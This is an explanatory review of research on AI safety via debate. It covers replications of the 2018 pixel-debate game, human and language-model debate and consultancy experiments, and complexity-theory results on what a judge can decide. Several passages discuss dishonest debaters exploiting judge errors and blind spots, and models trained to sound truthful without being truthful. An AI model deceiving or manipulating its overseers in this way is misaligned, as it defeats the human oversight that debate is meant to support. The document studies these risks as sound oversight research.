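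In 2019 Vojtěch Kovařík and a team at the third AI Safety Camp, where volunteers collaborate on safety projects, rebuilt the digit game and got similar results. They tested far fewer images than OpenAI had, only 100 for the strongest debaters. They also tried debates with ten pixels and a second dataset of clothing pictures. The honest debater won somewhat less often on the clothing pictures. Clothes fill more of the image than pen strokes do, which gives each player many more possible moves.

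The team found that moving second was a huge advantage for weak debaters, but most of that advantage disappeared with stronger search. They suspected that the player who moves last benefits mainly from having to look fewer moves ahead, which would make the advantage more a result of the search method than of the second player's chance to react.

They then used debates to train a system, which the 2018 paper had only proposed. A network guessed which digit an image showed, a debate tested the guess, and the network learned from the guess only if the guess won. The network never saw the true labels, yet its accuracy ended up significantly higher than the honest debater's win rate in the same debates. The team thought this was probably because some errors cancelled out during training.

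This project tested the alignment proposal more directly than the original experiment had, though the evidence is thin. To save computing time, the team limited debaters to 100 trial continuations per move, and noted that they did about as well as debaters choosing pixels at random. The training worked, but skilled argument therefore contributed little to it. The judge had also already learned from labelled digits, so the system still used labels indirectly.

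Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the pixel game into a mathematical model. In their "feature debate", the world is a long list of features, and each argument reveals the true value of one. After each debater has made N arguments, the judge gives its best estimate of the answer. If the answer depends on at most N features, the estimate is correct, because either debater alone can reveal them all. With one more relevant feature, the estimate can be as wrong as possible.

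For example, suppose each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the question is whether the number of 1s among N + 1 features is odd. The judge's estimate stays at one half until the judge knows every feature, because the last one could still change the answer. Neither debater can reveal all N + 1 features alone, so the best strategy for both is to answer "one half", which is always wrong. Digits are easier to debate because a handful of pixels can make one digit much more likely than another, and no single pixel can cancel the evidence from the rest. Good results on MNIST are therefore a poor guide to questions where one missing fact can reverse the answer.

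Kovařík and Carey also suggest checking whether the debaters' scores change a lot when they swap the order of play. If so, the debate is probably not tracking the truth well. By this test, the 2018 game does much better with precommitment than without it. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that feature debate leaves out high-level claims and the commitments that follow from them, and use the cat-or-dog game to illustrate this. They consider these commitments critical to debate's success.

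### Debate as a way to explain classifiers

In *Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates* (2022), other researchers used a similar game for a different purpose, to explain an image classifier's decisions. Players in a zero-sum game argue for and against a decision, using features from the classifier's own internal representation. The researchers tested the game on geometric shapes, MNIST digits and photographs of animal faces. An explanation can show why the classifier made a decision even when the decision is wrong, so success here is not evidence that debate leads a judge to the truth.

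Kori, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, continued this work with two agents that each argue for a different class. The agents may disagree about which side a point supports. In the paper's example, one agent cites pineapple on the pizza as a reason to avoid a restaurant, and the other treats it as a reason to go. Kori and colleagues found their debates more faithful to the classifier than conventional explanations. They measured agreement and persuasion between the agents but did not test whether a weaker judge could supervise a stronger system.

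In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) also wanted explanations, but with a mathematical guarantee. In their game, taken from the theory of interactive proofs, Merlin shows a classifier called Arthur part of an image to help him identify it, and Morgana shows him a part chosen to mislead him. Arthur sees one part at a time, isn't told who sent it, and may answer "Don't know". If he usually succeeds with Merlin and Morgana rarely fools him, then under certain assumptions Merlin's selections must contain real information about the class. Wäldchen and colleagues tested the guarantee on pairs of MNIST digits.

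They considered using the 2018 debate game and gave a counterexample to show why it would not provide the same guarantee. Suppose each object is a pair of neighbouring whole numbers, and belongs to class A if the even number is larger and class B if the odd number is. A 3 could then come from (3, 4), which is in class A, or (3, 2), which is in class B. But if Merlin always reveals the smaller number, Arthur can assume that any number he sees is the smaller of its pair, so when Merlin shows him the 3 from (3, 4), he correctly infers the 4. In a debate, Morgana can't exploit this assumption, because she can only reveal the other number, which completes the pair. When she speaks alone, she can fool him by showing the 3 from (3, 2).

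The counterexample shows that Arthur can reach a correct verdict from evidence that is uninformative in itself, which matters to anyone who wants to read a debate as an explanation. It doesn't undermine debate as a way to reach correct answers, because Arthur gets every answer right in this debate.

### A missing comparison

Few people have publicly argued that the MNIST experiment misled anyone. The most direct criticism is in the LessWrong post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, which also tries to improve the experiment. The 2018 experimenters compared debate only with random pixels. The post adds a comparison with consultancy, in which a single agent picks an answer and the evidence for it, with no opponent. Without this comparison, one cannot tell how much of debate's improvement over random pixels came from having an adversary and how much from having someone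 choose the pixels.

The new version divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four. The post covers MNIST, clothing and small colour photographs, with two variants of each. When the judge had trained only on random cells, as in 2018, a consultant became less accurate as it got better at choosing evidence, because it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Debate's accuracy stayed steady, and with the strongest agents it beat consultancy by 4.8% to 22.9%.

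A simpler method did almost as well as debate, so this result is weaker support for debate than it looks. Averaging the judge's opinions over many random selections of cells gave about the same accuracy as a consultant with no skill at choosing evidence, and debate never beat that consultant by more than 2.9%. On the post's interpretation, the opponent mostly stops the first agent from exploiting the judge, and the mechanism in the complexity argument contributes little.

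The 2018 judge also did not account for the strategic choice of its pixels, and Kovařík and Carey's model makes the same simplification. When the new experimenters trained the judge on the evidence each method produced, debate and consultancy performed about equally well. On MNIST, with judges given only the revealed cells, the consultancy judge reached 95.8% accuracy and the best debate judge reached 92.3%.

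These judges learned from the true labels during the game, which Irving and colleagues had wanted to avoid. The post acknowledges that this is unrealistic and presents it as a way to find out why debate works when it does. It also says debate may have a larger advantage in other settings. A judge that can learn to read four cells almost perfectly may need little help from an opponent, so the comparison undermines the digit game as evidence for debate more than it undermines debate itself.

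## What did researchers who tested debate on people and language models take from the paper?

From 2022 on, the main experiments on debate came from outside OpenAI. A group at New York University led by Sam Bowman published the first of them. Researchers at University College London, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere followed in 2024, and a team based mostly in Argentina reported new tests in October 2026. All of these experiments kept the format of two debaters defending opposing answers before a judge who knows less or is less capable than they are. None used the recursive structure of the prime-counting game or could claim that its debaters played optimally.

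In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, given a few weeks after his group's 2023 experiment came out, Bowman called the New York agenda a "fork" of an older series of ideas, credited the 2018 paper in particular, and warned that other people in AI safety may mean something different by "debate". He wanted language models to answer factual questions that no person could otherwise answer, and he cared more about being able to trust the answers than about getting one every time. His judge should therefore stay at 50–50 if neither side has made a complete case, even if one debater argued much better. Debaters also have to support factual claims with evidence the judge can check, such as a scientific paper or a piece of code that runs.

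The opponent has a smaller role in Bowman's version of debate than in the 2018 proposal, because his judge is supposed to see a complete argument. In the 2018 complexity argument, a judge who can only check a finished proof is limited to NP, and the opponent's replies take her beyond it. Bowman said that the adversarial part was not strictly necessary in theory, and that he kept it because he did not want to rely on human reasoning being infallible.

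### Arguments that did not help

Most of these experiments used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave professional writers a story, a question and one of two answers, and paid them to argue for that answer and pick out supporting snippets. The researchers were inspired by courtrooms and political debates rather than complexity theory, and cited the 2018 paper as an example of the idea. They hoped to produce training data for models that could explain competing answers.

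The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could search the story themselves. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that was tempting by two separate measures. On these, the judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and the snippets, and 71.7% when the arguments were added. The three conditions ranked the same way on the other questions. In a survey of 91 workers, nearly a quarter said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

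Each writer had argued without seeing the other side's case, so neither had pointed out the other's mistakes. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counterarguments. They chose the better half of 32 pilot judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. The judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly without arguments and 72.2% after reading arguments and counterarguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. They got most of the other questions wrong and abstained on a few. When the scoring gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, they answered 4.9 questions correctly for every one they got wrong, with or without the arguments.

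Poor writing does not seem to explain this, since two people who rated a sample of the arguments gave them more than 7 out of 10 on average. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate did not help with reading comprehension, though it might help with, for example, highly technical tasks. The experiment is weak evidence against the 2018 proposal because each debater faced only one rebuttal and the judge could look things up in the story.

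In November 2022, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that an unreliable adviser could be useful even without an opponent. People who answered hard questions while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did unaided. A fair test of debate therefore has to compare it with a single adviser as well as with no help.

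### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They also withheld the story from the judge, who saw only the question, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and any short passages they quoted. The software marked genuine quotations so that debaters could not invent them. This information gap, in which debaters can see material that the judge cannot, stands in for the gap in ability that researchers expect between people and future AI systems, as hidden pixels did in the 2018 digit game.

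In the single-adviser setup, which they called consultancy, one expert argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. They designed consultancy as a worst case of the usual way of training chatbots, which rewards answers that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, a model can learn to sound truthful without being truthful.

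Nineteen people took part between February and August 2023, including twelve undergraduates from the university's debate team. After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. Her score was

log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds she asked for. A judge who says 50% straight away scores −1, and one who is immediately certain of the right answer scores 0. If she gives the right answer only 5%, she scores about −4.3, so the rule punishes misplaced confidence heavily.

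Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, at 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and showed the judge less of the story, 3.5% against 5.8%. The average score was −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy. Judges would have scored −1, better than the consultancy average, by giving each answer a 50% chance without questioning the consultant. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.2 of the consultancy average, which would still be slightly below −1 without it because judges were often confident in wrong answers.

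When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 seldom found useful quotations and was bad at lying. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues took the comparison as evidence that debate works better, and consultancy worse, as the people or models arguing become more skilled. But they compared only two levels of skill, and people differ from GPT-4 in other ways.

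The researchers changed the 2018 rules by assigning each debater an answer, so that one side was always right, and by letting the judge ask questions. They also dropped the rule that a debater caught lying must lose, because honest debaters make mistakes and a judge cannot always tell whether a statement was a lie. At least one debater assigned the correct answer lied deliberately, thinking it would help. The researchers expected the rule against lying to become more useful with better debaters.

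Michael and colleagues suggested that longer debates, questions from the judge and hiding the story from the judge could each explain why debate worked here after failing in the same group's earlier experiments, but they had changed all three at once. They had also changed the comparison. Parrish's judges could search the story before any debater helped them. In 91% of the new debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, and a judge that unsure can gain from almost any relevant passage.

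### Language models as debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues kept the hidden stories and marked quotations but used language models as debaters. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. For the main results, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and the debate used the one that a model rated most persuasive. The judges were other language models or people, and 21 people gave 953 verdicts in the final test.

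| Experiment | Judges | Experts | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were. Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. In a tournament among twenty debaters built from four language models, debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters who were more persuasive overall. Khan and colleagues read this as support for the 2018 assumption that telling the truth is easier than lying, at least on these questions, and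 as weak evidence that optimal debaters would produce true information.

Their evidence bears more directly on the 2018 paper's central claim than the digit game's results did, because these debaters could make false statements. But companies had already trained the models to be honest, which may have made them poor liars. The debaters were also far from optimal. When human judges chose wrongly, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing bad quotations.

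Khan and colleagues were surprised that people were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. Extra rounds did not help the model judges either. Three changes might have explained why the results differed from Parrish's, and these findings made hiding the story look like the most important one.

The quotations also seemed to account for much of the benefit. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that a dishonest debater could invent a different story if there were no way to verify quotations. Google DeepMind researchers later pointed out that in one of Khan's additional tests, judges did better with the quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Parrish's crowd workers had also done better with snippets alone. If this holds generally, the benefit comes mainly from two opponents selecting evidence, and their arguments about it add little.

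### The same information for everyone

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate both with and without a text hidden from the judge. One co-author, Rohin Shah, had covered the 2018 paper in his newsletter. They considered a hidden text an artificial handicap, since a superhuman system would probably also be better than people at skills such as mathematics and logic. Of their nine sets of 128 questions, three had a text that only the debaters could see. In the other six, which included arithmetic, logic, science, common misconceptions and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was usually a weaker model.

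Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all the tasks. On tasks with a text the judges couldn't see, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than alone, though not as well as when they could read the text.

Without a hidden text, the results were mixed. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters. On the text-only questions, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat more accurately with debate than alone (p = 0.037), but debate made no significant difference for Gemini Pro 1.0. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged debates between copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative cases because both were weaker than the debaters but could still follow them. The researchers concluded that debate gave those two judges little or no advantage. They suspected that the judges' training was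 partly responsible, because language models get much more practice at answering questions than at judging arguments.

Kenton and colleagues said that beating consultancy is a weak test when the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time, so they added a version in which the consultant argues for whichever answer it would have given anyway. This consultant chose correctly on 84% of the text-only questions, and judges mostly agreed with it, including when it was wrong. In the matching version of debate, one debater defends its own choice and an opponent defends the other answer. Judges then caught many more of the wrong choices but rejected more of the right ones. Overall accuracy was no better than with the consultant, because a strong model is usually right and judges lose accuracy when they doubt it without good reason. For training, catching the wrong choices probably matters more,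 since a judge who agrees with everything will reinforce the model's mistakes.

### Tests with newer models

The strongest recent evidence in favour of debate comes from a study in which no text was hidden from the human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters and non-experts as judges. The debates covered ten scientific and technological subjects, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Judges chose between two specific statements before and after the debate.

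Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028). With consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. Debate thus seems able to correct people's existing mistakes. The story questions could not test this, because judges started with no opinion about the stories. The effect was modest, though. With two possible answers, judges who had read the debate were not far above chance. The five human experiments had 507 participants, about a hundred each, and with groups of that size the final nine-point difference between debate and consultancy could easily be luck. Carro and colleagues also tested whether the correction carried over to a related question on the same subject. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they described as a transfer of the benefit, but their own significance test gave p = 1.0.

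Language models benefited less consistently than people did. With no false belief built in, GPT-5.2 improved as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). In most other settings, debate gave the models no gain comparable to the one it gave people. These judges already knew most of the answers, so the debaters had less to teach them and perhaps more opportunity to mislead them. Carro and colleagues concluded that debate was promising for human supervisors but that its benefits might not extend to automated ones. This matters for cost, because developers would like models to do most of the judging.

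Other recent results suggest that the size and kind of gap between debaters and judge matter. Carro and colleagues cite work by Elasky and others (2026) in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It compares debate with consultancy and with judging the answer alone as ways to produce rewards for a stronger model. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the reported benefit does not depend on hiding a text from the judge. The same paper summarises a 2025 study by Engels and others of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given strength gap between overseer and overseen, but all four rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

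### Do these results support the PSPACE result?

The experiments support a weaker claim than the paper's. Having a second debater argue the other side often helps a judge who lacks information. The evidence is good when the debaters can quote from material the judge cannot see, and mixed otherwise.

In the complexity argument, debate gains its power from extra turns, so longer debates should have helped if the experiments drew on that power. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one and found no significant difference. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used debaters trained for the game, also reports equal accuracy for one and two rounds. When both debaters speak at once, a single round contains no replies, so judges can get the whole measured benefit without either debater answering the other.

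This doesn't count against the theorem, because the questions were too easy to need a long debate. A person can read one of the stories in under an hour, and the case for the right answer fits on a page. Bowman noted that if a debate about a story went on long enough, the debaters would quote all of it and the judge could ignore their arguments. Debaters could not list all the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ for a judge. Kenton and colleagues called the lack of benefit from extra rounds a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, but thought that models trained to debate might use the rounds better.

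Bowman said his method will fail if proving an answer means going through exponentially many cases, and the 2018 proposal was aimed at exactly such questions. He thought theorists still had to solve some open problems before the 2018 version could be put into practice. When an audience member asked what would happen if both debaters were confidently wrong, Bowman replied that the judge had to check everything herself, and that a successful debate would often be close to a proof. In the 2018 scheme, a judge who checks a proof can settle only questions in NP. Michael and colleagues saw the same limitation in letting judges rule only on positive proof, because judges can then no longer infer that a claim is true from a capable opponent's failure to refute it. They hoped to recover that inference as debaters improved.

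The other large difference is that the theorem's judge never makes a mistake. Suppose the judge in the game of counting the primes up to 15 is right about every number except 15, which she believes is prime. Alice can claim seven primes and split her totals as she did when she lost. Bob still follows the false count down to 15, but now the judge agrees with Alice. If Alice honestly says six, Bob can steer the debate to 15 and win, because the judge thinks Alice has missed a prime. When both sides play optimally, the judge therefore gets the total wrong despite being right about fifteen of the sixteen numbers, and the same would happen with a single error among 10³⁰ numbers. Optimal debaters find the answer that follows from the judge's beliefs, so their skill will not correct a false belief that affects the result, and may lead the debate straight to it.

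Real judges make more mistakes than that. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had decided wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and a logical error by the judge caused eleven of those wrong decisions. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, as Irving and colleagues hoped in 2018 that an honest debater would, but the judge failed to use it.

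Judges can also score well in an experiment despite having weaknesses, if the dishonest debaters are not skilled enough to find them. Michael and colleagues said that dishonest strategies capable of defeating debate might exist and that their student debaters might have missed them. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that the theory guarantees accuracy only once training has converged, and they had done no training. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and others (2026) have since argued on theoretical grounds that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries of varied judges might reduce the risk. When Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel, weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no kind of panel significantly helped the language models.

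Another questioner asked Bowman whether the best strategy in debate might be to hide fallacies in people's blind spots. He said the worry was real. He planned to use a small group of heavily trained judges and suspected that a careful judge would learn to avoid any fallacy after being fooled by it often enough, but he knew of little good evidence either way. He said nobody should rely on debate if training turned out to be unable to remove some flaws in human reasoning.

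## What drew theorists to the complexity argument?

While experimenters ran debates of a few rounds about short stories, a smaller group of theorists worked on the 2018 paper's complexity-theory argument, which such debates could not test. The mathematics was nearly forty years old, so they were not drawn by a new theorem.

### Debates before 2018

In 1981 Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer published their theory of alternating machines, which, unlike ordinary computers, can branch into several courses of computation. At some steps the machine accepts if at least one branch leads to acceptance, which works like ∃, or a turn of Alice's. At others it accepts only if every branch does, which works like ∀, or a turn of Bob's. The three showed that the problems such machines can solve in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE. Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper is essentially this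 result, restated for two debaters and a judge.

Complexity theorists had also studied debates themselves. In 1993 Anne Condon, Joan Feigenbaum, Carsten Lund and Peter Shor showed that a judge can decide any question in PSPACE, with a small chance of error, by reading the whole question but only a fixed number of bits of the debate, chosen using coin flips. In 1997 Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian analysed opponents who send the judge private messages. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, also mention work from 2013 on using competing provers to check whether outsourced computations were done correctly.

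Unlike these theorists, Irving and colleagues were proposing a way to train AI systems. This gave theorists problems they had little reason to study before, because an AI system can't compute forever, a person's time is expensive, and the only way to find out what a person thinks is to ask.

### A judge with limited patience

Kovařík and Carey wrote in 2019 that researchers had started to test debate but had mostly neglected its theory. The pair wanted to know when debate leads to the truth, and how to design debates so that accurate answers win. The PSPACE result seems to settle this only for a flawless judge chosen to fit the problem, so they used a simple, explicit judge instead.

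The judge in their feature debate hears a fixed number of true facts from each side. She starts with the right probability for every possible world and updates correctly, except that she ignores the debaters' reasons for selecting those facts. If her final estimate is f and the debaters answered a₁ and a₂, the first debater's payoff is

|f − a₂| − |f − a₁|

so each debater does best to answer whatever the judge will end up believing.

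Suppose the question is whether ten features all equal 1. Each had an even chance of being 1 or 0, and all ten are in fact 1, so the correct answer is 100%. If each debater gets five arguments, Alice can reveal five of the ten, while Bob uses his on irrelevant features. The judge then gives the other five a (1/2)⁵ chance, or about 3%, of all being 1, so both debaters should answer 3%. With nine arguments each, the judge's estimate rises to 50%, and it reaches 100% only with ten.

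In the 2018 game, Alice would win this debate at once by challenging Bob to name a feature that equals 0. Kovařík and Carey's debaters cannot issue such challenges, and their judge draws no conclusion from Bob's failure to produce a counterexample. The example is therefore weak evidence against the 2018 proposal, but it shows how much the 2018 game depends on such challenges.

In Kovařík and Carey's model, debate does better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence about a single hypothesis. They measure a fact's strength by how far it shifts the logarithm of the odds, so that strengths add up. It then no longer matters who speaks first, and there is only one best answer. A short debate can still mislead. Suppose the odds start even, thirty facts of strength 0.2 favour "yes", and three facts of strength 1 favour "no". A judge who knew all of them would be 95% sure of "yes". After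 three arguments from each side, she has heard 0.6 for "yes" and 3 for "no", and gives "yes" a probability of about 8%. She leans towards "no" until the "yes" side has made fifteen arguments. Dai had made this complaint in prose in 2018. Kovařík and Carey supplied a formula for the size of the error, which depends on how much evidence each side has left unused.

They also modelled stalling, in which Bob reveals an unlikely problem with Alice's answer and she has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fix. He can repeat this with other problems until the judge runs out of patience, and some problems may each take Alice several turns to fix.

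Their tools were game theory and probability, and complexity classes play no part in the model.

### Ranking proposals by class

In 2020, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger used the complexity framing much more directly. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, he sorted the best-known proposals by the complexity class each could reach, which he treated as a measure of how far beyond human ability the proposal could go.

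| Class | Problems in it | Proposals Hubinger placed there |
|---|---|---|
| P | solvable in polynomial time | imitating a person |
| PSPACE | solvable with polynomial memory | debate; amplification in its basic form; two relatives of amplification |
| EXP | solvable in exponential time | market making |
| NEXP | "yes" answers checkable in exponential time, given a proof | debate with cross-examination |
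| R | solvable by a computer at all | amplification and market making, with pointers to data too large to read |

Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* proposed a variation on debate in which one model predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of the procedure, and another looks for statements that will move that person's opinion as far as possible from the prediction. In cross-examination, a debater can question a copy of its opponent that has not seen the rest of the argument and so cannot adjust its answers to fit.

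The ranking assumes that the person can be any polynomial-time algorithm, including one chosen to suit the problem. It also assumes that training makes the models optimal, and it sets no limit on their computing power. Hubinger pointed out that the result depends heavily on optimal play. Debate drops from PSPACE to NP if one counts only the problems whose answers the person could verify herself.

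Hubinger's proofs were also only lower bounds. They show that a proposal can reach at least a certain class, so its place in his list may depend on how hard anyone has tried to prove a stronger result. In a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, he proved with help from Sam Eisenstat that basic amplification reaches EXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger. (HCH is an idealised form of amplification, in which a person consults copies of herself, who can consult further copies.) He marked the original list as out of date. The new result placed amplification above debate, whereas the 2018 paper had matched them to two definitions of the same class.

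A proposal that reaches a higher complexity class is not obviously better. One commenter asked whether it might be bad news that a proposal could solve a very large class of problems. R contains problems that would take any computer longer than the age of the universe, so the higher a proposal's complexity class, the less its optimal players resemble anything that training could produce. Hubinger replied that he had assumed what he needed for the proofs and thought of them as something like analogies that give a sense of how powerful the proposals are in theory. Irving and colleagues had also called their own argument an analogy.

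### How much of the debate must a judge read?

In the 2018 theorem, the judge reads the whole debate, which may be very long. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little she needs to read. They define a problem's query complexity as the smallest number of bits, counting both the question and the transcript, that she must read for the honest side to be sure of winning. The debate itself can be any length.

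Their main method starts from a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Suppose a circuit with s gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If her final answer is false, at least one output does not follow from its two inputs, and Bob points to that gate. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three bits of Alice's record, for the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits in total.

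Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the method to the judge herself. Take any debate that a polynomial-time judge could decide by reading all of it. When the debate is over, Alice adds a record of the computation by which the judge would reach her verdict, and Bob points to a step that is wrong. The judge checks only that step. The number of bits she reads depends on the size of the circuit that computes her verdict:

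| Length of the question, n (bits) | Verdict needs n gates | n² gates | n³ gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 | 23 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 23 | 43 | 63 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 33 | 63 | 93 |

Making a question a thousand times longer adds between ten and thirty bits to what the judge must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a million-bit question, for which they say about 20 queries are enough, however complex the problem. That figure is somewhat oversimplified. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, but the theorem allows it to be multiplied by a constant that depends on how much work it takes to reach the verdict.

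The theorem states that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log n) bits, meaning at most some constant times log n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a polynomially long advice string, which can depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself. The advice is needed to prove that every problem such a judge can decide is in PSPACE/poly. If she reads a·log₂ n bits and chooses where to look next based on what she has read, there are only about nᵃ places she could ever look. Deleting the rounds she would never look at leaves a debate of polynomial length. Her rule for where to look can be written as a table of polynomial size, which serves as the advice.

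No judge could do much better, because she must be able to reach every bit of the question that might matter. If all n bits matter, she needs at least log₂ n queries, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that letting her flip coins lowers this minimum by at most about three. The judge in Condon and her co-authors' 1993 work needed only a fixed number of bits, but they counted only bits of the debate, not bits of the question, so the results do not conflict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that previous work had not analysed how many queries the judge must make, and they do not cite the 1993 paper.

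Complexity theorists have a further reason to be interested. They want to show that some explicit problem needs large circuits, but the best bound they have is only about 5n gates. Proving that a judge needs at least log₂ n + 6 queries for a problem in NP would show that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates, so a question about supervising AI could lead to a breakthrough in a field unrelated to AI.

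The result is less useful as an estimate of how much human oversight debate would need. The debaters have unlimited computing power, and checking one step of the judge's reasoning works only if everyone has that reasoning as a circuit, which nobody has for a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the missing circuit among their open problems, along with how the count would change if the judge had to consult human values along the way. They nevertheless call the bound strong theoretical support for debate as a method of oversight in their conclusion, which seems premature while those problems are open.

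### Arguments that one mistake can overturn

Li and colleagues model human judgement from the start as an oracle, a black box whose answers the debaters can consult but not compute. Their protocol also makes Bob's job much easier, because he can choose one of Alice's claims at random instead of working out which is false, as he must in the 2018 theorem.

Suppose Alice defends a statistical assumption by saying that most published papers, two thirds of them, support it. If there is no such majority, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can then pick one of her supporting papers at random and have at least a one in four chance (1/6 divided by 2/3) of finding a false claim. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. In that case the protocol lets him object that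 her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from query complexity. Each subclaim gets a weight tᵢ of zero or more. The weights must add up to at least 1 in every set of subclaims where reversing all of Alice's answers would overturn her conclusion. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight, across all subclaims, that meets this condition. It is about 4 for the two-thirds majority and 50 for the bare majority.

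The protocol limits the total weight to ρ, and Alice loses if she exceeds it. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, and Alice breaks that one down in turn. After d levels, the judge decides a single small question. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she got wrong form one of the overturning sets, so they have a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The main theorem extends this over d levels, showing that an Alice who starts with a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever she does.

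With five levels, 99 subclaims per claim and ρ = 4, the full tree has about 9.5 billion endpoints, and one run of the protocol has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false answer. About 4,700 runs raise that chance to 99%. That is far fewer than the number of endpoints, but the judge must answer a question at the end of each run.

An Alice with a true answer always wins, on three conditions:

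- She can find a breakdown whose sensitivity is at most ρ at every step.
- She can answer every subclaim in it correctly.
- Everybody has agreed beforehand on a simple rule for combining the answers, such as a majority vote, and people can verify that her breakdown fits it.

Answering every subclaim correctly is hard, and Dai's honest debater, whose estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, would do badly at it. If Alice is right about the conclusion but wrong about a few of the papers, Bob will eventually pick one of those papers and she will lose.

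The limit on sensitivity also excludes much ordinary reasoning. A proof fails if any step fails, so a proof of 1,024 steps has a sensitivity of 1,024. Splitting it in half ten times doesn't help Alice, because each split has a sensitivity of 2, and these multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Li and colleagues think the restriction is natural for arguments that rest on fuzzy human judgement, where people should distrust a conclusion that any single mistake could reverse.

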